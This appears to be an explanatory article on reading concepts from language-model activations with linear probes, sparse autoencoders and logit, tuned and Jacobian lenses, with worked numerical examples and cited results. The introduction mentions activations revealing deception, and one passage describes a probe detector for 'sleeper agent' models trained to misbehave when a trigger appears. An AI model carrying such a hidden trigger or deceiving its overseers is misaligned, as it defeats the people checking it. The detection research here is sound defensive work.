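# Sparse Autoencoders, Lenses and Probes: How Well Each Reads a Neural Network's Activations

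## What does it mean to read a concept from a network's activations?

Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and lenses are methods for finding out which concepts a neural network represents while it processes an input. They belong to interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work inside. Each method starts from an activation, the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position in its input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one concept, chosen in advance, in an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. A lens turns an activation into a ranking of entries from the model's vocabulary. Researchers apply these methods mainly to language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do this partly for safety,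 since a model's activations might show signs of deception that do not appear in its text.

An activation in a large language model contains thousands of numbers, with no labels to show which ones relate to French, say, or dishonesty. Anyone who claims to read a concept from them relies on an assumption about how networks represent concepts, and needs evidence that the reading is right. The assumption is only partly true, and the evidence is easy to misinterpret.

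### From tokens to activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It converts each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer uses attention to move and combine information between token positions, then uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to transform the vector at each position separately.

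Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), writes the vector after any layer as the initial token vector plus every attention and MLP output so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual-stream vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

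Because each component's output is added to the stream, a component in layer 20 can use a vector that came from a component in layer 5. A researcher who looks at the stream between those layers sees many such contributions summed into one list of numbers, and has to separate them.

### Concepts as directions

In 2013, researchers observed that taking the word vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". This suggests that gender is a direction that one can add or subtract. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed more generally that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, has its own direction, and that an activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, one can measure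 a feature with a dot product (multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results) and change it by adding a multiple of its direction. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to represent features this way because most of a network's computation is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly represented feature in a single step.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Transformers represent the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak version has plenty of support, including evidence of directions for sentiment, latitude and longitude, and truthfulness. But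 Lee and colleagues object that it is hardly a hypothesis, because finding that one feature in one model isn't a direction doesn't refute the claim that some features are.

A failed probe is poor evidence that a network lacks the information, because the network may represent the concept under a different definition. Nanda and others examined an existing small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested that the model did not represent the board linearly. On the same activations, linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

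### Superposition, and why single neurons are hard to read

There is no reason to expect that concepts can be read from the residual stream one number at a time, though that would be simpler. One could rotate the whole space, apply the reverse rotation to the weights that read from it, and get a model that computes the same outputs with different coordinates. Inside an MLP, the individual coordinates, called neurons, do have a special role because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

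Superposition is the leading explanation. In a space of *d* dimensions, only *d* directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. A network can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions, each with its own direction. The features interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like slight activity in others. There is little interference when features are sparse, meaning that few occur in any one input.

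Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This has not been proven to happen in large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature.

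*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a layer needs to store *m* features when at most *k* are active at once. For a linear readout to recover every feature, the number of dimensions must grow roughly as *k*² log *m*, so the number of features can still be exponential in the number of dimensions. A nonlinear readout needs only about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions. A network can therefore store a feature as a direction that a linear probe cannot recover.

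Their framework also distinguishes the direction a network adds to represent a concept from the direction used to read it, which people often confuse. Say that "cat" adds (1,0) to an activation and "happy" adds (1,1). A dot product with (1,0) gives 1 for both. A dot product with (1,−1) gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy, so it isolates cat, even though the network never added (1,−1). Garg and colleagues call (1,0) the representation vector for cat and (1,−1) its probe vector.

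### The linear probe

To build a probe, a researcher collects prompts with and without the concept and labels them 1 and 0. She runs the model on each prompt and saves the activation at one layer. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses the activation at the last token, when the model has processed all the text that could reveal the concept. The researcher then fits a classifier to the labelled activations, usually by logistic regression. The classifier computes σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the activation, *w* is a vector of weights, *b* is a single number and σ is a function that maps any value to between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* to bring the output close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative ones, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the resulting direction, *w*, and cut-off on examples that she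 held back.

Subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one also gives a direction, without any fitting. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the positive examples average (2,1) while the negative ones average (0,1). The difference is (2,0), and the midpoint between the averages is (1,1). Subtracting the midpoint from a new activation, (1.5,3), gives (0.5,2). The dot product of this with (2,0) is 0.5×2 + 2×0 = 1, which is above zero, so the probe classes the activation as positive. Its second coordinate, 3, is far from the 1 in both averages, but this has no effect on the score because the class averages do not differ in that coordinate.

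Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* why logistic regression and difference in means can find different directions. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction, and another feature, whose direction is not at right angles to it, varies independently of truth in the data. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference, which improves classification but moves it away from the direction that represents truth. In Garg and colleagues' terms, logistic regression moves towards the probe vector, while difference in means estimates the representation vector. Marks and Tegmark tested both methods on LLaMA-2 models with simple true and false statements. Difference-in-means probes generalised about as well as the others, and their directions had more influence on the models' answers.

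### Scoring a probe

Accuracy depends on the cut-off, so most comparisons use AUC, the area under the ROC curve (also written AUROC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Moving the midpoint in the worked example would shift every score equally and leave the AUC unchanged.

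A high AUC on held-back examples is little evidence of how well a detector will handle distribution shift, a difference between the data it learned from and the data it meets in use. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately create such shifts, for instance by changing the language of the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Even one added word can be enough of a change, as earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that these probes may have learned how closely the names in a statement are associated. The names in "The city of Beijing is in China" are closely associated, and the statement is true. Adding "not" makes the statement false but leaves the association unchanged. A probe that learned association would therefore score well on the plain statements and fail on the negated ones, so Marks and Tegmark also trained probes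 on both kinds together.

### Present is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that the activation contains enough information to recover a property, but not that the model uses that information. Later layers may never use it, or the probe may have found only a correlate of the property, as with association and truth. A flexible enough classifier can also learn to compute the property even if the model doesn't.

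Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check on that last possibility. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of the same 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which word has which tag. They called the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity:

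| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes scored almost the same on the real task, but the control shows that the nonlinear one could have got most of its score by memorising. This is a large part of the argument for keeping probes linear.

Researchers still use control tasks, often choosing the random labels to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict whether copying a given activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Success was more common early in the reasoning, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat it by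 an average AUC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, questions the premise that random labels can have no basis in the representation. If they can have some basis there, control accuracy doesn't depend on the probe alone. In that paper, a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, even though other tests indicated that it was the more selective method.

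Control tasks can't settle whether the model uses the information, so researchers intervene on the activations. In amnesic probing, they remove the probe's direction from the activation and check how the output changes. Removing the worked example's direction, (2,0), changes the activation (1.5,3) to (0,3). If performance on some task drops, the removed information probably mattered, although the erasure may have damaged neighbouring concepts too. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn.

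Activation patching replaces activations with those from another run instead of removing them. Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt asking whether the statement that Toronto is in Canada was true, saved the activations, and copied them one at a time into a run where the city was Chicago. Activations at the end of the statement shifted the answer towards "TRUE", so they looked for a truth direction there. Adding that direction to the activations for false statements moved the model 85% of the way from its usual answer on false statements to its usual answer on true ones, and subtracting it from the activations for true statements produced 97% of the reverse shift. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, reproduced the result with shifts of 88% and 98%. This is about the strongest causal evidence available for a probe direction, but it covers only short factual statements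 in one family of models.

When a probe is only meant to flag inputs, it sometimes hardly matters whether the network itself uses the direction the probe reads. Barez and colleagues' survey describes a detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector's direction was the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, with no examples of the trigger or the misbehaviour. It picked out triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99. Its developers attributed this to the activations being so far apart that many directions would have separated them, which makes it an easy case. The survey also advises against judging a model's safety from probes, which is compatible with using such a detector only if flagging an input is treated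 as a separate task from certifying a model.

### What each method needs, and what it is for

A probe is useful only if you already know what to look for. SAEs and lenses can reveal concepts that nobody specified in advance, though a lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary.

They also differ in the data and labelling they need. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that the simplest lens reuses the unembedding and needs no data, while a probe needs labelled examples of its one concept. An SAE trains on a large amount of unlabelled text, but a person or another model has to label its dictionary entries afterwards.

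Reading a concept is also different from changing behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues treat intervention as a test of any reading. If a feature stands for Paris, increasing it should produce more text about Paris. They also cite a "predict/control discrepancy", in which the features that best predict a behaviour are not the ones that best steer it. The cat and happy vectors show one way this can happen. Adding cat's representation vector, (1,0), to an activation raises cat by one and leaves happy unchanged. Adding (1,−1), the vector that reads cat perfectly, raises cat by two but also lowers happy by one.

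## How does a sparse autoencoder split an activation into parts?

If superposition is the right account, an activation is the sum of a few feature directions from a very long list. A researcher with that list could work out which directions were present in a given activation. To learn the list, she trains a sparse autoencoder on a large number of unlabelled activations.

In the 1990s, researchers were already representing each natural image as a sum of a few learned patterns, and the results matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. Such methods usually run a new search for the best combination for every input, which is slow. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) notes that choosing the best *k* directions for an activation is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. An SAE instead uses a small trained network to estimate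 the combination in one step. The estimate is imperfect, and running a slower search on a finished SAE's dictionary can improve it.

### Encoding, decoding and the loss

The researcher first picks a layer, runs the language model over a large body of text and saves the residual-stream vector at each token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, used a billion tokens of web text for each SAE. For an activation *h*, the encoder computes

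*z* = ReLU(*E*(*h* − *c*) + *b*)

Here *c* is a vector that centres the activations and *E* is a matrix with one row per latent. Each row works much like a linear probe. The encoder takes the row's dot product with the centred activation and adds a constant from *b*. I'll call the result the latent's raw score. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, so *z* holds the strength of each latent. There are many more latents than numbers in the activation. The SAEs in Llama Scope, a public set for the model Llama 3.1 8B, have 8 or 32 latents for each of the activation's 4,096 numbers.

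The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Each column of *D* is one latent's direction, so the decoder multiplies the direction of every active latent by its strength and adds them up. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make the following loss small on average:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the strengths, and λ sets its weight. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE with no penalty could rebuild activations well without separating them into parts.

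Training penalises L1 because gradient descent can reduce it through small changes to the weights. L0, the number of active latents, would be a more natural penalty, but a tiny change in a weight almost never changes it, so its gradient doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. However, halving every strength and doubling every column of *D* halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each column at 1.

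### How to tell whether training worked

Two numbers describe a trained SAE: its L0, averaged over many activations, and its explained variance. Explained variance is the fraction by which the SAE reduces squared error compared with always guessing the average activation. A value of 0.8 means the SAE's squared error is 80% lower.

The missing 20% might greatly affect the language model's predictions, so researchers also replace *h* with *ĥ* while the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts text. They often report this as "loss recovered", on a scale where 1 is the original model and 0 is the model with the activation set to zero. Even a flawed reconstruction can score close to 1, because zeroing the residual stream ruins the predictions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and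 it scored 0.982. Yet with the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

Training can also leave dead latents, which never or almost never activate. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died, and an earlier SAE with 34 million latents had only 12 million live ones. Gao and colleagues cut the share of dead latents to 7% in their largest SAE with two changes. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent started out reading the same direction it wrote. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. This loss gives dead latents a gradient and brings many back into use.

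### Why sparsity favours combined latents

Suppose an SAE has three latents, with directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8), and the activation is (3,4). The first two latents can rebuild it exactly with strengths 3 and 4. The third can rebuild it alone with strength 5, since 5 × (0.6,0.8) = (3,4). The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the first solution has an L0 of 2 and an L1 norm of 7, while the second has an L0 of 1 and an L1 norm of 5. A penalty on either L0 or L1 is therefore smaller when the SAE uses only the third latent.

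Suppose (1,0) is the network's direction for "red", (0,1) is its direction for "square", and later layers use them separately. A single "red square" latent will still give the SAE a lower loss than two separate latents. The same would be true if the network treated red squares as one concept, because the loss depends only on the activations, not on how the network uses them.

The L1 penalty favors using the combined latent even when it doesn't fit the activation exactly. For the activation (3,1), using "red" at strength 3 and "square" at strength 1 gives an L1 penalty of 3 + 1 = 4. Using "red square" at strength 1.25 and "red" at 2.25 also gives (3,1), but the penalty is 3.5. Both options use two latents, so an L0 penalty, which depends only on the number of active latents, would be the same for both.

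Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE activates one latent at a time and so could give every activation its own direction. Its reconstruction and sparsity would be perfect, but it would explain nothing about the activations. Better reconstruction and sparsity are therefore weak evidence of a better dictionary.

The same pressure produces feature absorption, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Every "short" starts with S, so activating both is redundant. The SAE can activate one fewer latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general one off. The general latent then looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it fails to activate on a few arbitrary ones.

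### What the main variants change

The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, which means that the SAE underestimates the strength of latents it has correctly identified. Suppose one latent should have strength 5. At strength *z*, its loss is (5 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE gives it a strength of 4.5. Most variants after the original ReLU design are meant to separate selecting which latents are active from estimating how strong they are.

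The three-latent example shows why one ReLU can't easily both select which latents activate and set how strongly they do. If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the raw scores for (3,4) are 3, 4 and 5. All are positive, so all three latents activate, and the decoder returns (6,8). Adding a bias of −4 to each score switches off the first two latents but also cuts the third to 1, so the decoder returns (0.6,0.8). Letting the encoder learn different directions from the decoder helps, but doesn't always solve the problem.

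**Gated SAEs** split the encoder into one path that determines whether each latent is on and another that estimates its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first path. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that Gated SAEs removed shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for similar fidelity. Each training step takes 50% more computation, so they compared Gated SAEs with ordinary ones that had 50% more latents. Human raters who mostly did not know which SAE a latent came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

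**JumpReLU SAEs** give each latent its own threshold. Scores below it become zero, and scores above it stay as they are. With a threshold of 4.5, the scores 3, 4 and 5 become 0, 0 and 5, and the reconstruction is exact. The penalty is L0 itself. Neither the jump nor the L0 count gives a usable gradient for the threshold on a single activation, but the average loss over many activations changes smoothly as the threshold moves. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) estimates that change from the activations whose scores fall close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, its JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs at the same L0, and at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs.

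**TopK SAEs**, which Gao and colleagues introduced for language models, keep the *k* highest scores and set the rest to zero. They need no sparsity penalty, so they avoid shrinkage and have no λ to tune. With *k* = 1, the example again gives strength 5 and an exact reconstruction. With *k* = 2, the same encoder would keep 5 and 4 and return (3,8), so a fixed *k* adds error if the encoder hasn't learned to give unneeded latents a score near zero.

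**BatchTopK SAEs** let that number vary between activations. For a batch of *n* activations, they keep the *n* × *k* highest scores, so a complex activation can have more active latents than a simple one. Bussmann and colleagues found between one and more than 80 active latents per activation. The activations with very few were mostly those of the marker at the start of a text, which carries little information. A latent's output shouldn't depend on what else is in the batch, so after training the SAEs use a fixed threshold instead. This threshold is the lowest score kept in a batch, averaged over a number of batches.

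BatchTopK beat TopK at reconstruction on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest level. I wouldn't put much weight on these differences, because when Karvonen and colleagues tested the variants on a wider range of tasks, they often couldn't tell TopK, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU apart.

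**Matryoshka SAEs** do make a difference on those tests, perhaps because they address absorption rather than reconstruction. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a set of nested dictionaries, for example the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the loss adds up their errors. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 1,000 latents and "short" is not. If "starts with S" stays off for the word "short", the smallest dictionary loses that part of the activation and its error rises. Training therefore tends to keep the general latent on.

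In results Karvonen and colleagues added in 2025, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and did best on three tests of whether latents keep related concepts separate. But they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately at a given sparsity, and their advantage shrank or disappeared in smaller dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting the dictionaries doesn't guarantee that different training runs will produce the same useful latents.

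Yin and Townsend (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replace the sparse autoencoder's activation function with a trainable ratio of polynomials and report better reconstruction at the same L0.

Transcoders are a related method for studying a computation instead of a state. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts its output through a sparse layer of latents, so each latent describes part of what the MLP does. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) selects the active latents across layers under one shared limit.

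### How latents get their names

A trained SAE gives each latent an index number, a direction and a strength on any input, but no description of what it represents. To name a latent, researchers usually run the model and SAE over a large corpus and collect the passages where that latent is strongest. They mark the tokens that activated it and prompt a language model to describe what the passages have in common. If the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "more than meets the eye", the description might be "idioms".

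A simpler method needs no second model. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each latent with the five tokens that activate it most. Using a corpus of mathematics, this method labeled 99% of 131,072 latents, and the rest never activated.

A plausible label can still be wrong, so researchers score labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tests how well a language model can predict where the latent activates, given only the label. In simulation scoring, the model predicts the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation with the actual strengths. In detection scoring, the model only predicts which whole passages activate the latent, which takes about a thirtieth as many prompt tokens. A score combining detection with a similar test had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so the methods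 agree reasonably well but aren't interchangeable.

A label can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" scores well because it covers every passage where the latent is active, and randomly chosen test passages rarely contain "stop" in another phrase. The problem is worse in larger SAEs, where latents are more specific and random passages are less likely to reveal the mistake. A stricter test is to have a language model write new passages from the label and check whether they activate the latent. EleutherAI found that for a significant fraction of labels, they did not.

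A label can also be too narrow if it is based only on the examples that activate a latent most strongly. Those may all come from one kind of text, while weaker activations come from several. In EleutherAI's tests, labels based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths predicted new activations better than labels based only on the strongest.

Some latents are active on inputs with no clear pattern. One that EleutherAI examined was active on assorted function words and punctuation, but its direction made the model more likely to produce "she", "her" and "herself" next. This effect showed up when the direction was multiplied by the unembedding, as the simplest lens does with a whole activation. A score based on input passages can't confirm a label that describes a latent's effect on the output.

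*SAEExplainer* (2026) argues that the main bottleneck is now labelling latents accurately, rather than finding them. Because many latents respond to several unrelated patterns, *SAGE* (2025) keeps several explanations for each latent and tests them against new activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a latent directly from its decoder direction, so it needs no example passages when it writes a label. However, the model learns from existing labels, and its evaluation measures agreement with such labels, so a mistake shared by the training and evaluation labels would go unnoticed.

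### What the user chooses, and what it costs

An SAE works only on the part of the network whose activations it was trained on, so the first step is to choose a layer. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to contain many features but not so late that everything in it concerns the next token. Barez and colleagues report that the middle layers are the most studied and have the richest structure. Covering a whole model normally requires a separate SAE for each layer.

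An SAE's width is its number of latents. One latent in a narrow SAE often splits into several in a wider one. A latent for "bank" might usefully split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, but it might instead become an unhelpful detector for the token "bank" regardless of its meaning. Larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error.

Published TopK SAEs commonly set *k*, the number of latents kept active for each input, between 32 and 150. If *k* is too low, the SAE discards information. As *k* approaches the number of coordinates in the activation, reconstruction becomes trivial and the latents are active too often to mean much. Within the usual range, the best value depends on the task. Gao and colleagues found that a higher *k* made latents harder to explain with simple token patterns but, up to a point, made it more likely that a single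 latent would match a known concept.

An SAE can't learn a latent for a concept that never occurs in its training data, and it may not learn one for a rare concept if doing so would barely reduce the average error. Shu and colleagues describe "specialised" SAEs, which train on text retrieved from a chosen subject and give extra weight to the activations they rebuild worst.

Training large SAEs takes a lot of data and compute. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, used 4 billion tokens for each SAE with about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for each with a million. The wider Llama Scope SAEs have roughly 131,000 latents for 4,096 coordinates, so the encoder and decoder for one layer contain more than a billion weights. Cross-layer transcoders take even more compute, because the number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. Barez and colleagues put a full set for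 Gemma 2 9B at about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU.

Several approaches reduce the resources needed to build and label SAEs. Mendoza-Smith allows each latent's direction only a few nonzero coordinates, which on one 3-billion-parameter model cut the number of learned decoder values by a factor of 293 while keeping 84% of the loss recovered by a full decoder. Yin and Townsend's method adds 20 numbers to an existing SAE and takes 4 to 25 minutes on a consumer graphics card. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Anyone working with a Gemma or Llama model can also download SAEs trained by others and browse many of their labels on the website Neuronpedia.

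## How does a lens turn an activation into words?

A lens is a fixed map from an intermediate activation to a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the researcher reads off the tokens with the highest scores. An SAE latent starts out as a numbered direction that someone has to interpret, and a lens avoids that step. The three main lenses all end with the model's unembedding and differ in what they do to the activation first.

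### The logit lens

A logit is a token's score before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The logit lens takes the residual-stream vector *h* from an intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the last one:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*h*))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. *U* is the unembedding, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

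This can work because later layers only add updates to *h*. The logit lens sets those updates to zero. The method dates from 2020, when its predictions from successive layers of GPT-2 approached the final prediction fairly steadily (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*).

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies it to a small 34-layer Gemma model given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the top tokens are generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

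The logit lens is much less reliable on some other models. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. They give two possible reasons. First, later layers may add a large vector on average. The lens omits this vector, so the unembedding would receive an input unlike those it normally gets. Second, different layers may represent the same thing along different directions, so the unembedding, which is suited to the final layer, would decode earlier layers incorrectly.

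### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix *A* and a vector *b* for each layer:

tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(*Ah* + *b*)

The vector *b* stands in for the average missing update, and *A* translates the layer's directions into those of the final layer. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts *A* and *b* to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the correct next token, training does not reward the lens for predicting text better than the model does.

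Training a lens takes fairly little data, roughly 66 million tokens over 250 steps. A lens can also keep working after the model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. The lens matched Vicuna's output almost as well as one trained on Vicuna itself.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a third lens, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It also multiplies the activation by a matrix, but the matrix comes from measuring how the model responds to small changes instead of from training.

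Suppose one raises a single coordinate of *h* very slightly, at one token position, and lets the rest of the model run. The coordinates of the late residual stream all shift a little, both at that position and at later ones. The shift per unit of change is a derivative. The Jacobian is the table of these derivatives, with a row for each late coordinate and a column for each coordinate of *h*. The lens uses an average of many such tables:

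*J* = average of ∂*h*(late layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*)

The average runs over a set of prompts, all positions *t* in each, and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. The late layer is the last one in the basic definition. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues use the one before it by default, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings. The lens is then

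J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*Jh*))

If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was, this is the logit lens.

Take a model with two coordinates in which the unembedding's vector for "Mars" is (1,0) and its vector for "red" is (0,1). The activation at some middle layer is (0.5,2). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "Mars" a score of 0.5 and "red" a score of 2, so "red" comes first. Now suppose later layers swap the two axes, so that

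*J* = [0 1; 1 0]

Then *Jh* = (2, 0.5). "Mars" scores 2, "red" scores 0.5, and softmax gives "Mars" a probability of about 82%. The middle layer stored Mars on the second axis, which the logit lens reads as "red".

A regression such as the tuned lens could learn that swap too, but it can differ from the derivative when two coordinates are correlated. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal in the data, and a token's final score is 2*x*₂. The derivative is 0 with respect to *x*₁ and 2 with respect to *x*₂, which correctly shows that only *x*₂ has an effect. But the formulas 2*x*₂, *x*₁ + *x*₂ and 2*x*₁ all fit the data perfectly, so a regression could learn any of them. A tuned lens can therefore use anything in the activation that predicts the output, whether or not the later layers use it.

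Belrose and colleagues checked for this and found that the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens also tended to have a large influence on the model. But training a lens to match the output can still hide what the activation contains. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, *A* was close to the identity matrix and almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from *b*, which is the same for every activation. They also report that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate concepts and show the eventual output, which the next section examines.

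Derivatives can also miss how a token's score depends on the activation, because they describe only small changes. If the score were *x*₁² and *x*₁ were distributed symmetrically around zero, the average derivative would be zero, even though *x*₁ completely determined the score.

### Why average over contexts and later positions?

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word when a concept is present with the effect of how the concept is used in that prompt. In the spider prompt, strengthening the representation of "spider" might raise the score of "eight" more than the score of "spider", because the sentence leads up to a number of legs.

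Suppose it raises "eight" by 3 and "spider" by 1. In nine other contexts, all unrelated to legs, it raises "spider" by 1 and leaves "eight" unchanged. The average effect over all ten is 1 on "spider" and only 0.3 on "eight". Averaging keeps the effect that recurs across contexts and mostly removes the one that depends on the question. The remaining direction makes the model more likely to say "spider" if an occasion arises.

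Including later positions matters because the occasion to say a word may not arise at the next token. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted, the J-lens ranked "halfway" and "done" highly, although neither word was in the prompt or the output. The average can also cover only the current position, which makes the lens more like the logit lens, or only later positions. Gurnee and colleagues say their qualitative results hold for these variants.

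On Sonnet 4.5, the readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and turn into predictions of the next token in the last few. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the noise means that early layers hold nothing the model could put into words or that the average derivative is a bad approximation so far from the output.

### The J-space

Multiplying *U* by *J* gives a matrix in which each row is one token's J-lens vector. In the Mars example, the J-lens vector is (0,1) for "Mars" and (1,0) for "red", and their dot products with the activation give the scores of 2 and 0.5 directly. A J-lens vector therefore works like a linear probe for one word, but it doesn't require labeled examples.

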